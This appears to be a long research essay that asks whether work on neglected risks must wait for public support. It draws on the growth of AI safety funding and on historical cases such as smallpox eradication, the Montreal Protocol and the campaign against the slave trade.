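The free-market movement known as neoliberalism is closer to a case of storing research until society wants it. It began with a meeting of 26 scholars and thinkers in 1938, when opinion was moving towards central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded supporters to spend decades cultivating academics and journalists before seeking political victories. In the 1970s, high inflation and economic stagnation discredited the prevailing policies, and the movement had an alternative ready. But Muehlhauser thought the largest reason for its success might be that its policies benefited big companies and wealthy people, who could pay to promote them. Research on extinction has no comparable group of wealthy beneficiaries.

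Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom, both tried to win over the public first, and both grew very slowly. Their early advocates wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work. They won plenty of media attention and were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. When the United States wrote its National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded molecular nanotechnology.

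Sinick ranked public interest ahead of research, and these two cases count against that order, at least when the advocates are rude to the scientists they need. But they are weak evidence. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the early publicity made any difference, and both fields may have stayed small because it is doubtful that their central ideas are feasible.

### AI risk research from 2005 to 2026

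Research on AI risk is a more direct test, because it is what Sinick and his opponents were arguing about. The research began with private money. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small portion of that paid for the institute. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reportedly won Martin over at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy. SIAI depended on the investor Peter Thiel. One participant in the 2010 discussions said that Thiel had given it more than everyone else combined.

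The field of AI safety stayed tiny for years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) lists almost no events in the field before 2012, and the first technical lines of research it lists appear between 2015 and 2017. A catalogue like this depends partly on what its compiler could find, but the early budgets were small too. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated that the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. Two years later, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes.

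The donors changed as the field grew. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* notes that Thiel appears to have stopped giving shortly before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and that people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple first gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk charity, and then $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. The $30 million was more than four times the whole field's spending in 2016, although OpenAI did not spend it only on safety.

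Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, according to the head of its work on these risks in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for the main philanthropic funders, which add up to about $540 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

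| Year | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the two main institutes (AI Impacts) |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending across the field (AI Impacts) |
| 2016 | perhaps $6.6 million | Spending across the field (AI Impacts) |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by one funder (Coefficient Giving) |
| 2025 | $351 million | Commitments by the same funder (Coefficient Giving) |
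| 2025 | about $540 million | Six funders, with some double counting (*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*) |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Commitments that the largest funder expects to make (Coefficient Giving) |

The rows measure different things, so only the rough size of the increase is reliable. Grants committed in one year may pay for several years of work, and most of the recent figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even the largest funder's total for 2025 is uncertain. The bulletin put it at $400 million, using a public database of grants that also covers a fund for other catastrophic risks. Manifund (2026), which runs a platform for such grants, noted that the database also omits some very large awards. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate the more than hundredfold rise since 2014.

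The number of researchers has risen much less. A rough count based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work found about 600 people working full-time in technical research in 2025 and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The person who made the count admitted that the figures for large companies were partly intuition, and readers thought some of them were too low. The same person had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Someone who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI then, which would make the technical increase about twentyfold. For comparison, the United Kingdom alone had about 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023.

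Counts of papers show when mainstream researchers joined in. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 34 of the papers accepted in 2020 by the AI research venues it covered, or 0.5%, were on AI safety. By 2025 the number had risen to 1,282, or 6.4%. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. By then, public discussion of AI had grown enormously since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The count presumably includes many papers on the faults of current chatbots that the researchers would not connect with extinction.

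Governments started funding this research late and gave smaller sums. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026).

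### What the participants expected

The commenter in the 2010 debate who expected rich individuals to see the benefits long before the public did was right. Martin and Thiel were already giving money by 2010, and Tuna and Moskovitz were giving tens of millions by 2017, about seven years before AI safety made up even 2% of the papers at research venues. Sinick had replied that this gap might be short compared with the time needed to build a general AI. If he meant the gap before broad public concern, it lasted at least fifteen years from Martin's gift. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. If it does, the gap will have taken up most of the time available.

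Another commenter expected the field to grow quite slowly, even with heavy spending, from a few academics at Oxford to thousands of researchers. This was a reasonable forecast, as the field had about 1,100 full-time workers after fifteen years, and the heavy spending came mostly at the end. SIAI hoped to support at least ten full-time researchers one day, and the programmer who doubted that it needed money thought the hard part was finding ten good ones. He was too pessimistic about numbers. Organisers of research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

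Sinick's forecast looks better than a simple comparison of dates suggests. He wanted to interest the educated public first and established scientists second, and expected money and researchers to follow. Something like this happened in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sold well to the readers Sinick had in mind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others gave public warnings, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. The larger jump in papers after 2022 also followed a rise in public attention. Both episodes support his belief that interest attracts researchers.

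Bostrom could write the book only after Martin's money had given him years to work on the subject, which counts against waiting. The later surge also needed people who already knew the field. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If everyone had waited until 2023, far fewer people could have supervised newcomers or judged grant applications. Coefficient Giving also argues for hurrying because transformative AI may come soon and "the world isn't ready for it", whereas in the readiness argument, much the same observation is a reason to wait.

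Growth in money and staff doesn't prove that the early research was any good. The best example of useful early work is probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The system used those choices to estimate what the person wanted, and about 900 of them were enough to teach the robot a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. There was little public concern about AI risk to support the research, but it had the backing of companies with a commercial interest in the result. Some people who worry about AI think the method did harm, because it made chatbots useful and so accelerated the industry.

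MIRI's theoretical work was less successful. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the line of research most associated with MIRI dwindles to one entry in 2024, when MIRI changed direction. Value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want, no longer has separate entries by 2021. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also finds that research lines seldom die outright and that other lines more often absorb them. The decline of these lines fits Ord's warning that specific research done early may lose much of its value, though some of the people trained in that research were still useful.

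### The cost of working on an unpopular subject

In 2010, academics considering this research mainly had to weigh its effect on their careers. One well-informed commenter on *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* explained that some relevant subjects helped an academic career. Decision theory was respectable, and philosophers thought well of Bostrom's work on reasoning about one's own place in the universe. But economists did not see Robin Hanson's papers on the economics of machine intelligence as work that advanced a career, and Bostrom's research on superintelligence was a poor choice for a philosopher who wanted promotion. Even in the small field of machine ethics, a paper about military drones would help an author's career more than one about extinction.

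Tenure frees academics to change subjects, but Hanson had spent years on fairly standard topics to get it. The commenter saw that delay as a real drawback because it uses up some of a researcher's best years. Donations let a few people avoid the delay. For the rest, the commenter suggested presenting the problems respectably enough that established academics would spend some spare time on them, and named the philosopher David Chalmers as someone who had done so.

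Roko's evidence that friends and family punish altruists was thinner. Besides his own experience, he mentioned an important person in the existential risk movement whose partner had pressed them to be less involved, but he gave no details. He also cited studies in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private. He said each study was only a small amount of evidence. None of them examined what happens to people who work on existential risk.

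Several commenters doubted the whole mechanism. One argued that partners resent any activity that takes attention away from them, altruistic or not, and advised Roko to find different company, because people have a lot of freedom to choose whose opinion they depend on. Good company does seem to be enough for some researchers, and a few hundred like-minded people can provide it. But Roko had already written that believing in a grave danger that only a select group understands makes a person feel like a member of a cult. A group that avoids disapproval by withdrawing may also lose touch with outsiders who could correct it.

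Institutions can penalise researchers more heavily than friends do, and private funding doesn't always protect against this. The Future of Humanity Institute records that its faculty at Oxford froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, just as its subject was becoming fashionable. By its own account, AI companies, government agencies and specialised centres now pursue topics that had once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department". Public indifference cannot explain the closure, which shows that a department can make research impossible for administrative reasons even as outside interest in it grows.

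### When opponents stop an experiment

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is the hardest case for the view that researchers can ignore the public. It concerned solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The researchers planned to fly a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, and measure how the particles behaved. That was too little dust to affect the climate, and private donors had paid for much of Harvard's research on solar geoengineering.

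The team wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They objected to the technology that the experiment might lead to, and complained that nobody had consulted them. An independent advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment would not go ahead. Three years had passed, so it's hard to say how much the opposition contributed to that decision.

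The SCoPEx balloon experiment needed an airfield and a country's consent, which a rich patron could not supply. Computer modelling of geoengineering needed no such consent and continued. Most early work on AI risk was similar to the modelling, since researchers did it on paper or on computers they were already allowed to use. Research on dangerous pathogens is probably closer to SCoPEx, because it needs licensed laboratories and the trust of people who live nearby.

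The opposition in Sweden came from people who cared a great deal about the subject, and the balloon would have flown if they had been indifferent. Greater public concern can therefore make some research harder, and researchers who wait for it may find that the public opposes their work. That would also be a reason to consult people early, which the Harvard team had not done in Sweden.

### The fields that left no history

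Every success described so far is a field that lasted long enough for somebody to write about it. If a dozen people took up some unpopular danger in the 1970s, ran out of money and went back to their old jobs, they may have left almost no public record. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because sources were available, which favours fields that became large or notorious. Cryonics and nanotechnology did poorly, but even they kept enough supporters to leave a record.

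Suppose 100 small groups start work on neglected dangers, ten grow into fields, and historians write about nine of those ten and three of the 90 failures. A reader of the histories would see nine successes in twelve cases and put the success rate at 75%, when it was 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A difference that large could matter more to a donor deciding whether to support an obscure group than anything in the case studies.

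This bias matters less when answering the readiness argument, because one success is enough to refute the claim that research is impossible before the public cares. AI risk is a fairly good example of such a success, and bioethics is a more doubtful one. But these cases can't show that an unpopular field has a good chance of surviving, or that one more researcher would improve its chances much.

A fairer method is to choose organisations before knowing how they turned out. A 2010 list of institutes working on AI risk would have had SIAI and the Future of Humanity Institute at the top. By the end of 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute had closed, and SIAI, renamed MIRI, had moved its emphasis from technical research to public communication and policy. Both had lasted long enough for other people to take up the work, but a donor in 2010 could not have known they would.

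## Which large projects needed public support?

A few patrons can fund a research group, but research seldom removes a danger by itself. Someone also has to vaccinate people, ban a chemical or search the sky for asteroids, which usually costs more than a patron can pay or requires many people to obey a rule. If the readiness argument holds for any projects, it should hold for projects of this size.

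Five projects make a useful comparison: the American atomic bomb, the eradication of smallpox, the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the British campaign against the slave trade. They can show when each project came to need public support, but not how often large projects fail for lack of it, because all five achieved at least their first big aim.

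### Projects that a few institutions could carry out

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government's first spending on the subject was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942, and by the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion.

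Taxpayers paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, explained in a memo that the money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and from a fund called "Expediting Production". When officials wanted $800 million more in 1944, they briefed only seven or eight members of Congress, who hid the sum in a military spending bill. A reporter who later traced the money told this story in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* and found no real debate about it in either chamber. Senator Harry Truman grew suspicious of the project's expenses, but the secretary of war talked him out of investigating, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

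Atomic Archive calls the Manhattan Project's secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it let the project's leaders ignore peacetime politics. So an enormous project can need the agreement of very few people, at least during a war. That precedent is uncomfortable for anyone worried about extinction, because the same secrecy kept the public from objecting to a weapon that is now a standard example of an existential risk. There was no open political debate until 1946, when Congress took up the question of who should control atomic energy.

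The asteroid search shows that a small group can also work in peacetime and in the open. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began a regular search from Palomar Observatory in California in 1973. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal by about 2011. As late as 2009 it was spending only about $4 million a year on the work. The public knew of the danger from films and occasional alarming headlines, and seems to approve of the search. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, though the work had required nothing of them except a tiny amount of tax.

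A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half. The main obstacle was a lack of money for better telescopes, though more public enthusiasm might have helped.

### Projects that needed many people to cooperate

Officials began the effort to eradicate smallpox. The Center for Global Development reports that the World Health Assembly, where governments direct the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected the idea in 1953. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it again in 1958 and offered 25 million doses of vaccine, and the Assembly agreed the next year. The programme received little money for several years. WHO budgeted around $100,000 a year for it, according to the history magazine Origins, but the share of the world's people living where smallpox was endemic still fell from 59% to 31%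 between 1959 and 1966.

In 1966 the Assembly voted on a much larger campaign against smallpox. WHO was already running a failing malaria eradication programme, and its director-general doubted that any disease could be eradicated. The campaign passed by two votes, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. Healio (2013) estimates the total cost at $300 million, a third of it from international contributions. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, as writing that the affected countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease.

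The smallpox campaign needed people to accept vaccination, but it didn't need a mass movement. Teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, so they could succeed without persuading a whole country. They still needed families to report cases and let them in, but they needed this cooperation late, and from one village at a time. When people refused, some teams used force, as the historian Paul Greenough has documented in South Asia.

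Protecting the ozone layer required laws. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Refrigeration was harder to change because there was no ready substitute for CFCs, and a country that gave them up on its own would have borne the cost while others kept producing them.

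Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 the following March. In 1990 the treaty's members turned the cut into a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Ordinary people hardly had to change their lives. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could expect to sell the substitutes.

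The campaign against the slave trade depended most heavily on public opinion. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in May 1787. They needed Parliament to outlaw a trade that made money for merchants and planters, who had many friends in Parliament. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors in Bristol and Liverpool, and the committee spread it through pamphlets and meetings.

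The Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. The next year about 390,000 people signed 519 petitions, many families gave up sugar grown by slaves, and the Commons voted 230 to 85 for gradual abolition. The Lords stalled, war with revolutionary France made popular movements look dangerous, and the trade went on for another fifteen years. In 1806 the abolitionists won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented largely as a war measure. The Commons passed full abolition in February 1807 by 283 to 16.

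| Project | Who began it | Who paid | What the public knew | When wide support became necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Physicists and government scientists | US taxpayers, about $2.2 billion | Almost nothing until August 1945 | Not during the war |
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–77 | Health officials | Mostly the affected countries, out of about $300 million | Little, except where teams worked | When teams reached people's homes |
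| Asteroid search, from 1973 | A few astronomers | NASA, about $4 million in 2009 | Films and news stories | Not so far |
| Montreal Protocol, 1974–87 | Two chemists | Chemical companies, their customers and an international fund | A good deal from the mid-1970s | For the spray-can ban, and to a lesser degree for the treaty |
| Abolition of the slave trade, 1787–1807 | A committee of twelve | Subscribers, then merchants who lost the trade | A great deal by 1792 | Almost from the start |

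The cases broadly support a distinction between projects that a few institutions can carry out and projects that need laws, taxes or changed behaviour from many people. Taxes fit the second group less clearly, because some tax-funded projects went ahead without public support. The Manhattan Project spent $2.2 billion of tax money without taxpayers' knowledge, and the asteroid search cost too little for them to care. A large, visible tax in peacetime would probably need their support.

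Even the projects that needed wide support could begin without it. Clarkson's evidence and Molina and Rowland's chemistry came before most of the public concern about the slave trade and the ozone layer, and helped cause it. If the abolitionists had waited for Parliament to be ready, they would not have done the work that persuaded it.

By this standard, much technical research on AI risk resembles the asteroid search. A binding limit on AI development would be more like the Montreal Protocol, because it would take laws in several countries but would directly constrain only a few companies. That comparison is too hopeful in one respect, since DuPont had another product to sell, while an AI company that agreed to stop building more powerful systems would have no obvious substitute.

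### Having a plan before anyone is interested

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews about American health and transport policy to study how subjects reach a government's agenda. He described three largely independent processes. Officials notice problems, often after a disaster or a striking new statistic. Specialists refine proposals for years, dropping those that look impractical or too expensive. Elections and changes in the public mood alter what politicians want to do.

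Occasionally the three come together and open what Kingdon called a policy window. A persistent advocate can then attach a finished proposal to the problem that is getting attention. Windows close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter or another event intervenes. Since a workable proposal takes years to prepare, anyone who starts when the window opens will usually be too late. In the invented model with V = E × R, a policy window is a brief jump in R, and the benefit depends on how much E already exists.

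The asteroid search is a fair test of whether large projects need public support. In January 1992, astronomers working for NASA published a plan for six telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Nobody funded it. In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, leaving dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same week, a House of Representatives committee told NASA to work out how to catalogue the large objects that might hit the Earth, which the astronomers had already mostly done.

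Kingdon's account is right about the order of events but fits the other details less well. NASA did not commit to the ten-year goal until 1998, so the window either stayed open for four years or mattered less than it seems. NASA also relied on cheaper telescopes than those in the 1992 plan. Congress had asked for that plan after an asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth in 1989, so an earlier burst of attention helped to produce the proposal.

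Something similar happened with smallpox on a smaller scale. WHO's headquarters spent about $65,000 on smallpox research between 1960 and 1965, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, and a committee of experts drafted a plan for a stronger campaign in January 1964, two years before the Assembly's close vote. One could object that historians can always find a window after a policy has passed. Kingdon's theory is better at explaining success than at predicting when it will come, but that uncertainty is a reason to prepare early.

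### Do voters need new values first?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations count for nothing, because a catastrophe would kill so many people alive now. They argue that voters therefore needn't change their values, contrary to one version of the readiness argument, in which governments will not spend much on preventing extinction until voters care about distant generations.

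Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They list measures the US government could take, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, making laboratories safer and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

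The rest is the arithmetic that American agencies use for road safety:

1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill an average American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
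4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Their least secure number is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which they call plausible but do not defend in full. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so there is some room for error. But if the total risk is a tenth of their estimate and the measures remove the same share of it, the benefit falls to about $65 billion and the measures fail the test. Voters can accept this argument without new values, but they or their officials must believe the danger is real, which is also a kind of readiness.

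The case for preventing pandemics is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't depend on anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that figure, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year.

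Governments still don't reliably act on cost-benefit analysis. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. President Biden's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but by Shulman and Thornley's account spending has not risen much. One law added about $2 billion, and Congress cut another $2.7 billion from a larger bill during negotiations. American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but that requirement mostly blocks bad rules. It doesn't oblige anyone to propose good ones, and it doesn't determine the budget.

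The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging exception. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that figures like these help explain why the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, supported the treaty. The public already knew about the ozone layer and industry was becoming more supportive, which also helped.

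Shulman and Thornley recognise that campaigning for a safer world is politically difficult. Everybody would gain from one, but campaigners bear much of the burden and get a tiny share of the benefit, and politicians have little to gain from raising the subject. Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the long-term future to do this campaigning. So they do recommend outreach, but of a kind that can appeal to voters' own interest in staying alive.

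### Is political will the bottleneck for AI?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works on AI risk and wants no delay, makes the best recent case for readiness. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that additional effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

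Segerie begins with existing safety measures that companies or governments don't use. For example, American law still doesn't require companies that make custom DNA to check whether a customer's order is dangerous. He argues that AI companies compete too hard to adopt costly measures voluntarily, so governments have to enforce them. Officials won't do that while they don't believe in the danger, and he thinks most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about it. He wants to raise the number of advocates in American AI policy from about one for every 3.6 researchers to at least one per researcher.

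Some of Segerie's evidence is firmer than the rest. He reports that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or anything as bad.

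He cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt first estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, and later revised the 7% to 19%. These are one person's judgments, but even the revised estimate is a large reduction.

The claim that research is no longer the constraint is more doubtful. Segerie cites a rating of AI companies' risk management in which the best company scored 35%, while one that copied every good practice in the industry would score 59%. The gap supports his complaint about unused measures, but a score of only 59% also suggests that the known measures leave much undone. He concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and limits his claim to current and near-term systems.

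Segerie largely accepts the first two premises of the readiness argument, at least for government action, and recommends outreach to a fairly small group of powerful people. He comes closest to discussing conventional problems when he takes interest in a suggestion that people may come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. That is advice about how to start a conversation on AI, and it gives no reason to fund humanitarian work such as bed nets first.

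Polls from 2025 suggest that the public was readier than he implies, but was not paying much attention to AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and 43% were concerned that it might cause human extinction. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. Yet when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, only about 1% mentioned AI. Segerie also notes that AI was absent from a Pew ranking of 24 national problems, but Pew chose the problems, so the absence is weak evidence of what people thought.

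An opinion can make a law easy to pass even if people don't think about it enough to put much pressure on politicians. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York followed with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither state had a mass movement to prevent human extinction, and the interests of people alive today could justify both laws.

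National governments moved less. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but many of the ban's opponents were concerned about children or musicians. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Segerie feared that the Union might never impose a serious penalty, and he thinks it has mostly failed to do so under its social media law.

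In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments, mainly about hacking. Segerie says that the ministers' staff he met were usually concerned only about hacking, and that an American executive order that followed left out biological weapons and loss of control. The G7 countries' ministerial declaration also omitted loss of control. However, by July 2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. In Canada, one campaigner brought together MPs from several parties and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

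This record supports Segerie on strict national rules and international agreements, for which there was plainly too little political will in mid-2026. It doesn't support a general claim that society was unready, because two large states had already acted. The Canadian hearings also suggest that a little outreach in the right place can change readiness within months.

### Attention that comes too early

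Some people who work on AI risk have worried instead that public support could come too soon. In 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed public warnings that AI could cause extinction, and politicians began to repeat them. One researcher feared that if dangerous AI were still twenty years away, the public would spend the first ten enjoying useful products and would remember the warnings as a false alarm. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the danger became real.

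Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly, so the warnings would not look silly. By 2026 that reply looked more plausible than the worry. But one critic had argued that steady improvement without a disaster might make people feel safe, and there hasn't been enough time to rule that out.

Smallpox eradication nearly failed to win support because of the malaria programme, which had promised eradication and run into trouble, convincing many people that eradicating any disease was impossible. D. A. Henderson recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that malaria took 20% or more of WHO's funds in the 1960s. If two or three delegates had voted differently in 1966, the overconfident malaria campaign might have prevented a better one against smallpox. Delegates would probably have been less sceptical if the malaria programme had not promised too much.

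Early attention can also produce bad rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks hurried governments will lock in the wrong approach. Segerie answers that their disagreement mostly comes from how likely each thinks a disaster is. That seems right, although even someone who expects a disaster should want to avoid a rule that does nothing to prevent it.

A warning may even speed up the thing it warns against. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can push people into racing one another or founding new AI companies, and OpenAI is the usual example. An older example is Einstein's letter, which warned of a German bomb and helped start the American project, though Germany never came close to building a bomb. Segerie replies to Ngo that advocates now have specific requests ready, which again supports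 doing the detailed work before the attention arrives.

Some false alarms do no lasting harm. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later when older photographs showed it would miss. NASA still adopted its ten-year search goal two months later. Astronomers began to check one another's calculations before announcing a danger, and in 1999 they adopted a scale from 0 to 10 for telling the public how worried to be.

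## Does relieving poverty and disease make a society readier?

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, when extreme poverty was far more common than it is now. That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the readiness argument, but a milder version is still possible. Relief may make a society more willing to deal with remote dangers, and may do so well enough to deserve funding for that reason. Premise 3 of the full argument is that relief raises readiness, and premise 4 is that it does so better than anything else the same person could do.

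### How relief might lower the risk

Sinick suggested in 2010 that political instability encourages groups to race desperately to build and use powerful technologies, so greater stability should reduce existential risk. He also thought that people make better decisions when they find their lives fulfilling, and that economic growth might bring a good future sooner, though he found this last point the least convincing. Since stability, quality of life and growth tend to rise together, he thought it possible to promote all three at once.

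These are all flow-through effects, and Sinick offered them as beliefs, without evidence. The claim about stability holds only if relief makes countries more stable and instability drives dangerous races. The second condition has some support. Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme after losing a war with India in 1971, when it was poor and had just lost more than half its population to the new state of Bangladesh. But the largest nuclear race was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both fairly stable at home and afraid of each other, and reducing malaria in a third country would not have eased that fear.

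Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell made a claim similar to Sinick's about decisions when he told an interviewer, "You can make humanity smarter by making it wealthier and happier." Researchers could test part of this claim, because some charities give cash to randomly chosen villages. Years later, they could ask whether the recipients plan further ahead than their neighbours or care more about preventing rare disasters. A positive result would not show whether their governments make better decisions. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said they had thought about the question for about fifteen minutes, saw no strong reason to expect happier people to handle AI or engineered pathogens better.

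In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the related hope that humanity will grow wise enough to manage its technology. He grants that less prejudice and more thought about the future might lead people to take existential risks more seriously. But he calls these trends moderate and familiar, and thinks they are very unlikely to end a period of high risk on their own.

Sinick's point about growth concerns the value that humanity loses while a good future is delayed, rather than readiness. Reaching that future sooner only helps if humanity survives to enjoy it. He accepted that it matters more for technology to develop safely than quickly. He thought growth would become the better use of money only once existential risk research had so much funding that another dollar achieved very little.

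### Security and what people worry about

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed the best-known theory of how prosperity changes public concerns. From the 1970s he argued that people who grow up with enough food, income and safety come to care more about self-expression, political participation and the quality of life. He called these values post-materialist. He based the theory on the ideas that people most want what they lack and that their values mostly settle by early adulthood.

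In his standard survey question, people pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Those who pick order and prices count as materialists, and those who pick the other two count as post-materialists. In Western Europe, younger generations chose the post-materialist pair more often than older ones and largely kept this preference as they aged, which suggests that it came more from their upbringing than from being young.

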